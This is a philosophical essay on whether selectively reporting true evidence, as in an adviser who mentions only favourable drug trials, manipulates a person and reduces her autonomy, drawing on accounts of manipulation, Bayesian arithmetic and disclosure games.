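# Manipulation and Autonomy: Concealed Evidence and Truth-Tracking Influence

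## What do persuasion, manipulation and autonomy mean?

Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor open argument, and that people usually regard as objectionable. Philosophers disagree about what exactly it is and what makes it wrong. Many argue that it is wrong because it interferes with autonomy, a person's ability to govern her life by her own judgement and values. It is hard to say which kinds of influence do this, since people change one another's minds all the time, usually without harm.

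Suppose an adviser wants a patient to take a drug that researchers have tested in several trials. In some trials patients improved; in others they did no better than on a placebo, or suffered side effects. The adviser knows all the results but tells the patient only the favourable ones, without exaggerating them. She thinks over what she has heard, finds it convincing and takes the drug. Everything he told her was true, and he neither threatened nor pressured her. Yet he seems to have wronged her, even if the drug happens to suit her.

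One proposal is that manipulation is wrong because the manipulator withholds evidence. On this view, influence reduces a person's autonomy when it systematically conceals contrary evidence, meaning true information that she would reasonably count against the belief in question. It respects her autonomy when what she comes to believe depends, through her own assessment, on what is true. Both claims need testing, and one could be false even if the other is true. For example, concealment might reduce autonomy even if influence that tracks the truth, a phrase that still needs a definition, sometimes reduces it too.

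### Coercion, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is anything one party does that changes what another believes, wants or does. Coercion works by making the consequences of refusal worse than anyone could reasonably accept. Rational persuasion works by openly offering reasons and evidence that the other person can assess. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, illustrates both with people who want money from a woman named Valerie. A robber tells her to choose between her money and her life. A charity worker points out the moral reasons she has to help people in need. Both appeal to her ability to think, but the robber presents a consideration that he expects to overwhelm all others.

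Now suppose Valerie's brother wants the money. Whenever she hesitates, he reminds her of what he once gave up for her, until she pays to be rid of guilt she has no good reason to feel. This is a guilt trip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) starts by listing it among ten everyday tactics of manipulation, along with nagging, exaggerating the advantages of one option, and making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the manipulator's.

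Not all influence that falls between coercion and rational persuasion is manipulation. A man who wears cologne on a date hopes to attract the other person by something other than reasons, but few people would call him a manipulator. Todd suggests two explanations: the man exploits no special knowledge of his date's psychology, and both of them know that people do such things on dates.

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a case close to the adviser's in a 1986 book on informed consent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. A physician makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses to take a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the physician. Faden and her colleagues call this manipulation because refusing is awkward but not overwhelmingly hard. The adviser applies no such pressure,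 and his patient *is* convinced. What he does looks like rational persuasion, except that he has picked the evidence to produce the verdict.

Whether that makes him a manipulator depends on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers have variously tied to bypassing reason, to trickery and to pressure. Accurate information is the least suspect form of influence, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that the choice of which information to give might be manipulative. Its example is the nutrition facts on a food packet, which may nudge shoppers to choose by health instead of taste.

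### What manipulation is, and why it is wrong

People can disagree about what counts as manipulation and still ask whether a particular influence is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates an identification question (which forms of influence are manipulative?) from an evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). Defining manipulation as wrongful influence, much as murder means wrongful homicide, combines the two questions. The philosopher Allen Wood objects to such definitions because anyone who condemns an act should be able to point to facts about it that give a reason for condemning it, and a word that already means the act is wrong doesn't identify those facts.

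A definition of manipulation can also be too broad. Someone who counts every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion as manipulation, and who also holds that manipulation is always wrong, must condemn wearing cologne. Even some clear cases of manipulation don't deserve condemnation on balance. Most people would think an interrogator justified in playing on a captured terrorist's feelings to learn where she has hidden a bomb. A common view is therefore that manipulation is presumptively wrong, meaning that it is wrong unless something about the situation defeats or outweighs that presumption.

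Manipulation is often wrong because it harms the person manipulated, but harm cannot be the whole explanation. Most people still object to manipulation for someone's own good, and the adviser's patient may do very well on the drug. Some philosophers say that a manipulator treats a person as a device to operate, and others say that he undermines her autonomy. In an influential 2005 paper, Sarah Buss doubts that undermined autonomy explains much of the wrong, because a manipulated person still makes her own choice and the manipulator usually counts on her making it. The strength of this objection depends on what autonomy requires beyond making a choice.

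### Three senses of autonomy

The adviser did not take away any of the patient's options, so if the patient lost anything, it was not freedom in the ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, which concerns a person's ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires and values that move her are independent and authentically hers. Philosophers have explained in several ways what makes desires and values a person's own.

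On the view associated with Harry Frankfurt, people are autonomous when they endorse their own motives on reflection. A smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes is at odds with the desire that moves her, unlike one who is content with the craving. Only how a person's attitudes fit together matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that, on this view, an addict who doesn't object to his addiction governs himself, regardless of where his attitudes came from or how well informed they are. By this standard the patient is autonomous, because she wants to take the drug and, on reflection, is glad that she wants to.

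Thought experiments about mind control are a problem for this view. Todd describes neuroscientists who implant a chip in a man's brain and use it to give him a desire to rob a store. To make sure that he acts freely by Frankfurt's standard, they also give him a desire to have that desire. He now endorses his motive, but the neuroscientists still seem to control his life. Some philosophers, including John Christman and Alfred Mele, conclude that autonomy requires a motive to have come about in an acceptable way. It is hard to say which ways are acceptable. Upbringing and circumstance shape everyone, and ruling out only the influences that destroy autonomy would be circular. This historical view gives the patient a stronger case, because her wish for the drug came about through a filter she did not know about.

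Autonomy in a more practical sense is the ability to direct one's life by one's own judgement, which means weighing reasons, reaching conclusions and acting on them. Accounts differ on whether this ability requires responding to the facts. Some require only that a person can reason from what she believes and wants, and adjust her motives accordingly, so she can be autonomous and badly mistaken. Stricter accounts require that her motives respond to the reasons there actually are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Othello, who kills his wife on a false suspicion, as a counterexample to the stricter accounts. He is disastrously wrong about what he has reason to do, but he is still the author of what he does. However, a person who authorises an action under a mistaken description of it has, in one sense, not authorised what she is really doing. In that sense, the patient who agreed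 to a drug that had done well in its trials did not agree to one with mixed results.

The slanted consultation doesn't take away her basic autonomy, the status as a self-governing person that most adults have and that protects them from unchecked paternalism. But autonomy can also be local, relative to a single motive or decision, and the proposal about concealed evidence needs to claim only a loss of local autonomy.

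### Ordinary and global manipulation

The chip belongs to a debate about free will in which "manipulation" has a special meaning. Philosophers in that debate imagine someone reprogramming all or most of a person's mental states, by neurosurgery, supernatural intervention or brainwashing, and ask whether people in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature determine everything anyone does, are any freer than the victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this global manipulation and contrasts it with the ordinary, everyday kind. Few writers have explored how the two relate. Todd observes that the neuroscientists manipulate their subject as an engineer manipulates the controls of a machine, and that it would be odd to call them manipulative people for that.

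The proposal about concealed evidence concerns ordinary manipulation, not reprogramming. The adviser relies on the patient to reason normally and draw the obvious conclusion from what he gives her.

### Epistemic autonomy and trust in experts

The patient's complaint is primarily about a belief rather than a motive, so the form of autonomy most directly at stake is epistemic autonomy, which means forming beliefs by weighing evidence and testimony for oneself. This must allow for some trust in advisers, since no patient can run her own drug trials. Matheson and Lougheed, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on the subject, quote Elizabeth Fricker's description of a supposed ideal thinker who "takes no one else's word for anything". Fricker thinks any human being who tried to live by this ideal would have to be paranoid, severely lacking in cognitive ability or deeply irrational.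 John Hardwig thought that he would end up with crude and untested beliefs if he tried it himself.

In *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, Matheson argues that this ideal confuses autonomy with independence. He describes a Maverick, who refuses to take anyone's word and so knows very little, and a Codependent, who defers on nearly everything, including whom to defer to. An autonomous thinker manages her own inquiry, which includes deciding when to work a matter out herself and when to leave it to someone better placed. She can't directly control what she ends up believing, just as an applicant can't control whether he gets the job, but she can control the steps that lead there. Matheson (2022) remarks in *Why Think for Yourself?* that thinking for oneself is typically not the best available way to reach an answer, so the sensible step is often to ask someone else.

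Trust of this sort has conditions. Matheson and Lougheed quote a 1972 passage by Thomas Scanlon, who says that an autonomous person may rely on the judgement of others if he can give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct, and if he is prepared to "weigh the evidential value of their opinion against contrary evidence". The patient may have excellent reasons to trust the adviser, such as his training and his record, but she cannot weigh his opinion against evidence that he is keeping from her.

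Matheson distinguishes two senses of "epistemic autonomy", a trait of character and freedom from interference in one's inquiry. The patient may have the trait in full, since she listened, thought and deferred where it was reasonable to defer. If the adviser damaged her autonomy, the damage was to her freedom from interference.

### Lying, misleading, concealing and not mentioning

The adviser did not lie, because he believes everything he says. On the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it to be true. Keeping silent is not lying on this definition either, unless the silence itself amounts to a statement. In a 1987 California case, for example, a prospective juror committed perjury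 by failing to raise his hand in response to questions, because the court treated the unraised hand as the answer no. Some writers extend "lying" to any withholding of information with intent to deceive, but the narrower use distinguishes acts that may be wrong for different reasons.

Philosophers call it paltering when someone says something true so that the listener will infer something false. In a standard example, John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks, so that John will infer she hasn't seen him. Valentino has been ill, but Mary had a date with him the night before. An adviser would be paltering if he answered a question about side effects by saying how well the patients in the largest trial had slept.

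A person can conceal something without saying anything. Suppose someone hides a section of the newspaper so that a housemate will not learn of a distant earthquake. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan (1977) count this as deception because it prevents a true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that the housemate ends up ignorant rather than mistaken, and that keeping a person in the dark is different from deceiving her. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, likewise distinguishes withholding information from both lying and deception. On that narrower view, the adviser could conceal a great deal from the patient without deceiving her about whether the drug will help, because it may in fact help.

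Concealment means keeping contrary evidence from someone in order to affect what she believes. The purpose matters because nobody can report everything. An adviser may leave out a trial because it tested a different dose, because the appointment is nearly over, or because he has never heard of it. The omission may be careless, and it may leave the patient with the same gap in her knowledge as concealment would, but he did not make it to influence her beliefs, so it is not concealment. A rough test is whether he would have mentioned the trial if it had come out the other way.

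Concealment is systematic when it is a standing policy. A doctor who once holds back an alarming result from a frightened patient, and may tell her the next week, has concealed something but not systematically. The adviser in the running example held back this year's bad result and would do the same next year, so he would never tell the patient about evidence against the drug, however much there was.

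## What separates manipulation from legitimate persuasion?

Philosophers have offered at least half a dozen accounts of manipulation, and the adviser counts as a manipulator on only some of them. Most of these accounts began from more flagrant cases than his, such as hypnosis, guilt trips and Iago's plotting in Shakespeare's *Othello*.

### Bypassing reason

The most popular idea is that a manipulator gets around or interferes with a person's reason. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, quotes Lawrence Stern's phrase "subverting or by-passing another person's rational or moral capacities", which many later writers adopted. The best example is subliminal advertising as commonly imagined, in which a message too brief to notice makes someone buy a drink. Advertisers probably can't do this, but if they could, the buyer's reasoning would play no part in the purchase.

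Everyday manipulation rarely avoids reasoning altogether. A guilt trip, for example, works only on someone who thinks about what she has done and what she owes others. A definition that requires manipulation to avoid reasoning therefore excludes guilt trips, as well as nagging and gaslighting. A looser definition counts any influence that works by something other than reasons, but it would again make wearing cologne on a date manipulative. It would also include graphic pictures of the harm smoking does, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, may move a smoker without telling him anything new.

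The adviser doesn't bypass the patient's reasoning, since he relies on her to think about the trial results. "Subverting" is a better fit. Cohen counts paltering, and treating evidence of correlation as evidence of causation, among the methods that bypass or subvert reason. In both cases the listener draws a bad inference, but the patient reasons well when she concludes that a drug that did well in every trial she has heard of probably works. The adviser subverts her reasoning only if someone can subvert reasoning by choosing the evidence available to it.

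Cass Sunstein's chapter *Defining Manipulation* (2025) describes manipulation more broadly, as a failure to respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This fits the adviser's case better, because someone can fail to respect a capacity without impairing it. However, it doesn't settle how much he has to tell her to respect her.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Gaslighting is a good example, because it fails once the victim sees what is going on. The definition also explains why manipulation would threaten autonomy, if autonomy requires people to reflect critically on what moves them. They can't reflect on an influence they haven't noticed.

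By this definition the adviser is probably a manipulator. The patient knows that he is recommending the drug, but not that he has filtered the results he reports. It is less clear whether she could easily have found out. If a short search would have turned up the other trials, his influence was not hidden in the required sense. Yet it seems odd that the same conduct should count as manipulation only when the patient can't look things up.

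Hiding an influence is also different from hiding evidence. If the adviser announces at the start that he will mention only results in the drug's favour, his influence is in the open, but the unfavourable trials are still hidden. Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* describes the reverse case. A homeowner bakes cookies before an open house because the smell will make visitors keener to buy. Few visitors will realise how the smell is affecting them, but she has hidden no facts about the house. The proposal about concealed evidence therefore differs from the hidden-influence account.

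Many familiar kinds of manipulation aren't hidden. Nagging, for example, is hard not to notice. Radim Belohrad holds that what the manipulator hides is his intentions, and that he always projects intentions other than his real ones, but a teenager who nags for a new phone makes it plain what he wants. Susser and his colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence and accept that overt influence like nagging doesn't count. Werner (2024) reports in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that they classify it as coercion or as persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons. This saves their definition, but it puts a guilt trip in the same class as an argument.

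### Trickery

In a 1996 paper, Robert Noggle compared a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the matter at hand, desires should follow what the person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should draw her attention to what matters most. On his account, someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move another person's lever away from its ideal setting, as Iago does with all three of Othello's. A year earlier, Claudia Mills had defined manipulation more narrowly, as knowingly offering bad reasons disguised as good ones.

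Barnhill challenges Mills's account with the case of a homeowner who bakes cookies to attract buyers but isn't offering them reasons of any kind. Noggle's account covers this case, since the smell of baking is a poor motive for buying a house. It is a good motive for buying a cookie, though, and Barnhill doesn't think a baker manipulates passers-by when he sets a fresh batch in an open window. The homeowner and the baker use the same technique, but the response it produces suits only the decision to buy a cookie.

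Barnhill thinks Noggle was nearly right, but that his account counts too many cases as manipulation. Suppose a strategist persuades a president to start a war by pointing out that it will help him get re-elected. The president's motives fall well short of any decent ideal, but Barnhill regards this as ugly advice rather than manipulation. She therefore adds that the person influenced must fall short in a way that is typically against their interest, or is unlikely to serve it on this occasion. She also excludes lying and plain intimidation, and admits that these exclusions look ad hoc.

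Trickery accounts give the patient a fairly strong case that she was manipulated. Her belief that the drug will help may be true, but on Barnhill's reading, Noggle's ideals include attending to all the true and relevant considerations, and the adviser has made sure that she attends to only half of them. Barnhill's added condition doesn't change this, because deciding on slanted evidence is typically bad for patients, even if this one does well. Mills's definition is harder to apply, because each favourable trial is a reason to take the drug. If the adviser disguised anything, it was the fact that these trials were only part of the record.

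A harder question is whose ideals count. Noggle chose the influencer's, because people disagree about which emotions and considerations suit a situation, and an influencer may not know the other person's ideals. This choice also makes manipulation resemble lying, which depends on what the speaker believes. It follows that sincere influence is never manipulative. Noggle accepts this even for a racist who stirs up racial fear that he sincerely believes is appropriate.

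Suppose the adviser believes that the drug works, and regards the unfavourable trials as flukes that would only confuse the patient. If he thinks the ideal belief for her is simply the correct one, he is moving her towards that ideal and does not manipulate her. If he also thinks that she ought to decide on all the relevant evidence, he is knowingly keeping her from that ideal and does manipulate her. Whether he is a manipulator then depends on his opinions about what makes a belief good, which is strange.

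Werner makes this point with an invented character, Egon, who is convinced that other people are in their ideal state whenever they serve his interests. Egon deceives them and plays on their feelings without scruple, yet by Noggle's test he can never count as manipulating anyone. An objective standard, which Jason Hanna and others prefer, would count Egon as a manipulator. But unless it also includes a condition about the influencer's intentions, it seems to count anyone who honestly passes on a mistake as a manipulator too.

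### Pressure and the Mistake Account

Peer pressure, nagging and emotional blackmail need not involve any faulty belief or feeling, so accounts of manipulation as trickery have trouble explaining them. They are the best examples for the view that manipulation is pressure too weak to be coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King give an early example, in which a physician lets a patient see that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug.

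Iago is a counterexample to the view that all manipulation works through pressure, since he puts none on Othello. Barnhill also doubts that all mild pressure is manipulation. Two strangers at a clearance sale grab the same coat, and one glares and tells the other to let go or be sorry. The other doesn't expect violence but lets go anyway. Barnhill would call that intimidation rather than manipulation. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation works through it, so the adviser may still be manipulating in another way, even though he applies no pressure.

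One remedy is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow did something like this in 1978, when he defined it as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This definition covers more cases but doesn't explain why people use one word for two such different things. In his 2025 book, Noggle tries to explain this with the Mistake Account, which holds that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention. In pressure, it is *akrasia*, or acting against one's own better judgement. A mother who thinks her son should not have a phone, but buys him one because his nagging has worn her out, makes a mistake by her own standards.

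But it is sometimes sensible to give in to pressure. In another of Barnhill's cases, a couple are discussing a camping trip that one of them doesn't want. The other calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?", and they cheer. The reluctant parent agrees so as not to disappoint them, which by then may well be the right decision. Barnhill calls this manipulation of a situation rather than of a person, and excludes it from her definition. Noggle could exclude it too, but he would still need to show that every remaining case of pressure depends on weakness of will. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, he allows that this part of his theory may not convince people.

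The patient very likely believes something false about the evidence, for example that the trials generally went well. If so, the adviser has induced a mistake, even though she is not weak-willed and even if the drug helps her. The case is harder if the patient formed no opinion about other trials, because her mistake would then have to be giving too much weight to the results she had. Noggle suggests that his account could also be put in terms of tracking reasons, an idea that Moti Gorin, Hanna, Massimo Renzo and Michael Klenk have developed in different ways.

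### Manipulation as a cluster

After so many counterexamples, some philosophers have concluded that manipulation can't be defined. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation is connected with many features, including shrewdness, pressure, ulterior motives and the omission of information, but that none of them is necessary or sufficient. Barnhill finds this view tempting, and jokes that she will fall back on it when readers raise "seventeen counter-examples" to her own account.

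Cohen sets out a more elaborate version in the rest of his 2025 book. He thinks people see an influence as manipulation when it seems apt to describe it as operating someone like a mechanism. The description seems more apt the more the influence has these features: the influencer means to operate the person this way, gets into her head, exploits her vulnerabilities, conceals what he is doing, affects her in ways she doesn't want, and departs from what people would expect in the situation. No single feature is decisive, and most come in degrees.

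The adviser has some of these features. He is not open about filtering the results, he departs from what patients expect of a medical adviser, and he exploits the patient's dependence on him for information. But he has no special insight into her mind, and giving someone results to think about is not much like pulling a lever. He falls somewhere in the middle, and would be closer to the paradigm if he cared about the results only as a means of getting her to take the pill.

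A view of this kind can't be refuted by a single counterexample or used to settle a disputed case, and Cohen accepts that there are no clear boundaries. He counts much harmless behaviour as manipulation, such as quietly soothing someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes well, and concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad. If he is right, the patient learns little from knowing that the adviser manipulated her to some extent, because she would still need to say what was wrong with it.

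These accounts disagree about the adviser mainly because some focus on how the patient reasoned and others on how she got her evidence. A second patient might hear the same favourable results from a nurse who knows of no others. Both patients would then have the same evidence, reason equally well and reach the same belief. The nurse has not manipulated anyone, so if the adviser has, the difference must lie in what he knew and why he withheld it, rather than in anything the patients thought. This is a reason to consider how the adviser filtered the evidence, even if no general definition of manipulation mentions filtering.

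### Manipulation without concealment

Manipulation does not always involve concealment, however. When teenagers press a friend to smoke, he knows what they want and how they are trying to get it, and he may know as much about cigarettes as they do. Barnhill describes a father who doesn't want his daughter to spend her money on a holiday in Brazil, and who tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She may see what he is doing and still feel guilty enough to cancel the trip.

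Rudinow gives an even purer case. A man is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife starts to seduce him. He accuses her of trying to manipulate him into staying home, and she cheerfully admits it. He knows all the facts, including her motives, yet both Rudinow and Barnhill think she is manipulating him. Following Susser and his colleagues in denying that any of this is manipulation looks like changing the meaning of the word to protect a theory.

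Someone who thinks that concealment matters has a better reply, which is to concede that not all manipulation conceals evidence but maintain that systematic concealment reduces autonomy. Nagging can work without concealing evidence, so it doesn't count against this narrower claim. Other forms of manipulation may reduce autonomy in other ways. Michael Cholbi, for instance, suggests that wearing down someone's resistance can leave her with intentions that don't reflect her considered values. To refute the narrower claim, a critic would need a case in which someone systematically conceals contrary evidence without reducing the other person's autonomy.

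The proposal can identify one important way of reducing autonomy without defining manipulation. This makes it more modest than a full definition, and an influence that conceals nothing may still be suspect. For example, a charity that publishes every figure about its work may still shame people into giving.

A few cases are hard to classify. One is a tactic Robert Goodin describes, overloading people with information until they are desperate for some way to make sense of it. In Barnhill's illustration, a member of Congress gives a speech about a spending bill, full of acronyms and programmes that most citizens have never heard of, and then shows a chart with one red line pointing down. She may have left nothing out, but if the speech contained contrary evidence, no ordinary listener could have found it. Burying evidence for that purpose is close to withholding it. A defender of the proposal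 has good reason to count it as concealment, because what matters is whether listeners can weigh the evidence, which they can't do without first picking it out.

### Emotional appeals and framing

An appeal to emotion is not manipulative merely because it is emotional. Noggle imagines someone vividly describing the plight of starving children in Rwanda so that the listener will feel sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight. He calls this "non-rational counselling". Barnhill makes the same point by changing the story about the father. This time his daughter has embezzled money from her employer, and he tells her all weekend that what she did was wrong and that she should give the money back. She feels as guilty as before, but now he thinks she ought to, and Barnhill doesn't consider it manipulation.

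An emotional appeal is probably legitimate when the emotion fits the facts, but people who disagree about whether an appeal is manipulative often disagree about whether the emotion fits. Barnhill observes that people argue about sad films in the same way. Some viewers think the music makes them sadder than the story warrants, and others think they were as sad as they should have been.

An emotional appeal may also affect how people treat evidence. If the adviser told the patient about one man's terrible death from her disease, and then read out the unfavourable results while she was too frightened to take them in, he would have disclosed everything but made sure that the disclosure didn't help her. It would be much harder to object if he told her the same story and then gave her a day to think.

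Framing raises a different problem. There is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when the surgeon tells them that 90% of patients survive it than when he says that 10% die. The two statements are equivalent, so a patient who hears one can work out the other. A surgeon who picks the first has not hidden any contrary evidence from her. If he reduces her autonomy, he does it by using her reaction to the wording.

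Defenders of such framing point out that the surgeon can't avoid it, since he has to give one figure or the other, or put one first if he gives both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and can't help bumping into people. When he notices a rival for the job standing by the door, he bumps him out onto the platform just as the door closes. Jones can't excuse that bump by saying that some bumping was inevitable. Likewise, the surgeon isn't entitled to choose a description for its effect on patients just because every description has some effect.

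The reply shows that inevitability is a weak defence, but not that the surgeon acts as badly as Jones. Much depends on his aim. A surgeon who says "90% survive" to calm a patient whose fear is out of proportion to the risk is helping her judge it better, and by Noggle's 1996 test he isn't manipulating her. A surgeon who says it because the hospital needs to fill its operating theatres is harder to defend. On the hidden-influence account, the two may be equally manipulative, since neither patient notices the effect. Giving both the survival and death rates would remove most of the objection, even though one still has to come first.

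### Is there a separate wrong of manipulation?

In a 2023 paper, Sophie Gibert defends what she calls the Reductive View, which holds that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right of the person, specifically a right against interference. She argues against the common view that manipulation is wrong because it makes the other person reason worse, citing cases in which someone does this and seems to do nothing wrong.

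*Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024) describes several cases. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the ties so that the ties will seem cheap by comparison. A lawyer picks an expert witness partly because the witness is a charming family man whom the jury will like. A basketball player taunts her opponent for playing it safe, hoping the opponent will take foolish risks. Gibert's intuition is that none of these people wrongs anyone, even slightly.

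Parmer replies that many people object to such tactics in law, bargaining and sport, so Gibert's intuitions about them prove little. And if the tactics are permissible, this may be because competitors follow conventions that serve goods they share, such as the pleasure of the game, in which case manipulation could still be presumptively wrong. Gibert also discusses a negotiator who plays on a hostage taker's fragile masculinity to make him surrender, and observes that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology afterwards. Parmer answers that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, and that locking people up is still presumptively wrong.

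The most important case for the adviser is one where the manipulator tells the truth. Molly and Sue both want to go out with Tom, who isn't tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert agrees that Molly wrongs Tom, and argues that this is because he has a right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert assumes this right without defending it. She has no general theory of our rights against interference. Such a theory would have to forbid misleading people but permit manipulating them, and the two are so similar that it is hard to see how it could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar concern, that Gibert's explanation should rely on rights we have independent reason to believe in.

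Renzo, who has also criticised Gibert's view, thinks manipulation is wrong in itself. On his account, a manipulator exploits a person's ability to respond to reasons, rather than shutting it down, so that her deliberation serves his ends. This treats her merely as a means, which Kant held to be wrong. Renzo extends the point to manipulation for someone's own good, where the manipulator still imposes an end on her instead of leaving her free to choose it. The adviser fits Renzo's account well, since his plan relies on the patient thinking carefully about what he tells her.

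If Renzo is correct, the patient can complain of that directly. If Gibert is correct, she has to appeal to some other right. In a medical setting she has a good one, because doctors and ethicists already accept that patients are entitled to relevant information before they consent to treatment. Parmer's charge that Gibert invents rights as she needs them therefore has less force here than in the case of Molly and Tom. It would have more force if the adviser were a friend who had read about the trials and owed the patient no professional duty. The patient would then have to say that he misled her, although everything he said was true.

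## How can a selection of true statements mislead?

Each favourable trial the adviser reports makes the patient a little more confident in the drug, and he never reports anything that would lower her confidence. Simple arithmetic shows how wrong she can end up, even if she draws the correct conclusion from every result she hears.

### Ten trials

Suppose that before hearing any results she thinks the drug has a 50% chance of working. This starting probability is her prior. Each trial has a 60% chance of coming out favourable if the drug works and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Researchers run ten trials, and the result of one has no effect on the others.

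Bayes' rule gives the probability she should assign to a hypothesis once she has new evidence. After a single favourable trial, the probability that the drug works is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6, or 60%.

Several trials are easier to combine using odds, meaning the probability that the drug works divided by the probability that it doesn't. Her odds start at 1. Each favourable trial multiplies them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each unfavourable trial multiplies them by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, so one favourable and one unfavourable result cancel out.

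If the drug works, the most likely outcome is six favourable trials and four unfavourable ones. If an adviser reports all ten, her odds become 1.5⁶ × (2/3)⁴ = 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25/3.25, or about 69%. If the drug doesn't work, the most likely outcome is four favourable trials and six unfavourable ones. Her odds are then 1.5⁴ × (2/3)⁶ = 0.44, a probability of about 31%. Both outcomes leave her far from certain but move her towards the truth.

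Now suppose the adviser reports only the favourable trials, and she believes there were no others. If the drug works, she hears of six successes, which raise her odds to 1.5⁶ = 11.4 and her probability to about 92%. If it doesn't, she hears of four, which raise her odds to 1.5⁴ = 5.1 and her probability to about 84%. With full disclosure, her probability was 38 percentage points higher if the drug worked than if it didn't. Now it is only 8 points higher, so her belief hardly depends on whether the drug works.

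Here, more research makes the mistake worse rather than correcting it as it normally would, because each new trial is another chance of a favourable result to report. The table shows the probability the patient assigns to the drug working after a typical set of results.

| Trials run | All reported, drug works | All reported, drug doesn't work | Only favourable reported, drug works | Only favourable reported, drug doesn't work |
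|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 31% | 92% | 84% |
| 20 | 84% | 16% | 99% | 96% |
| 40 | 96% | 4% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

More trials bring her closer to the truth if all the results are disclosed, but if the results are filtered, more trials only make her more certain that the drug works, whether or not it does.

She misdescribes her evidence. She reasons from the fact that six trials were favourable, when her actual evidence is that an adviser who reports only favourable trials reported six. Bayes' rule gives different answers for these two facts, because the second would be much less surprising if the drug were useless. But she had no reason to suspect that the adviser was leaving out unfavourable trials, so it would be harsh to call her irrational.

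### When the patient knows about the filter

If she knows that researchers ran ten trials and that the adviser reports only the favourable ones, he gains nothing by withholding the rest. If he reports six successes, she infers four failures and arrives at 69%, just as she would if he had told her everything. If he reports four, she infers six failures and arrives at 31%.

The listener needs to know both that the evidence was filtered and how many trials there were. Suppose she knows about the filter but thinks it equally likely that there were ten trials or fifteen. Six successes out of ten would raise her probability, but six out of fifteen would lower it, so she ends up almost exactly where she started, at 50%. She is no longer overconfident, but if there were ten trials, she misses most of the increase in confidence that six successes would justify. Someone who keeps the number of trials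 secret can therefore do some harm even to a listener who knows he is selective.

This is also bad for the adviser when the drug works, because he has good evidence and can't get her to believe it. He might do better to show her everything.

### Reading silence as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately turned this idea into a general result. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a "persuasion game" between a salesman and a buyer who doesn't know how good the salesman's product is. The salesman has several pieces of data about the product. He may report or conceal any of them, but he can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can check or because the law forbids false advertising.

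A simplified version shows why concealment fails. Suppose each of many sellers has a certificate that grades his product from 1 to 5, with every grade equally common. If all of them hid their certificates, buyers would assume an average grade of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show theirs. Buyers would then know that the remaining sellers have a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so sellers with a 3 would show their certificates too. That lowers the average among the rest to 1.5, which gives sellers with a 2 a reason to do the same. Only sellers with a 1 gain nothing by disclosure, so buyers can infer that anyone still hiding a certificate has a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

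In Milgrom's game, the buyer adopts a strategy of "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman withholds information only if it is very unfavourable. The salesman can then do no better than disclose everything. If this result held generally, a rule against lying would be enough to protect the adviser's patient.

It depends on strong assumptions, however. Disclosure must cost nothing, or a seller with a decent product might stay silent because a certificate was too expensive. The buyer must also be able to tell that the seller is withholding something. The patient can't do this if she has no idea how many trials there were, or if some advisers, like the nurse, have heard only of the favourable results. The more such advisers there are, the less she can infer from silence about the rest. Finally, the buyer has to draw the sceptical inference, and sellers have to expect her to.

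*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people infer bad news from silence. In its laboratory game, a sender had private information and could disclose it or keep silent, and a receiver then acted on what the sender did. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas full unravelling would have led them to disclose almost everything. The experimenters also asked both sides what they believed. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted in line with their beliefs, but many of them believed that undisclosed information was more favourable than it was.

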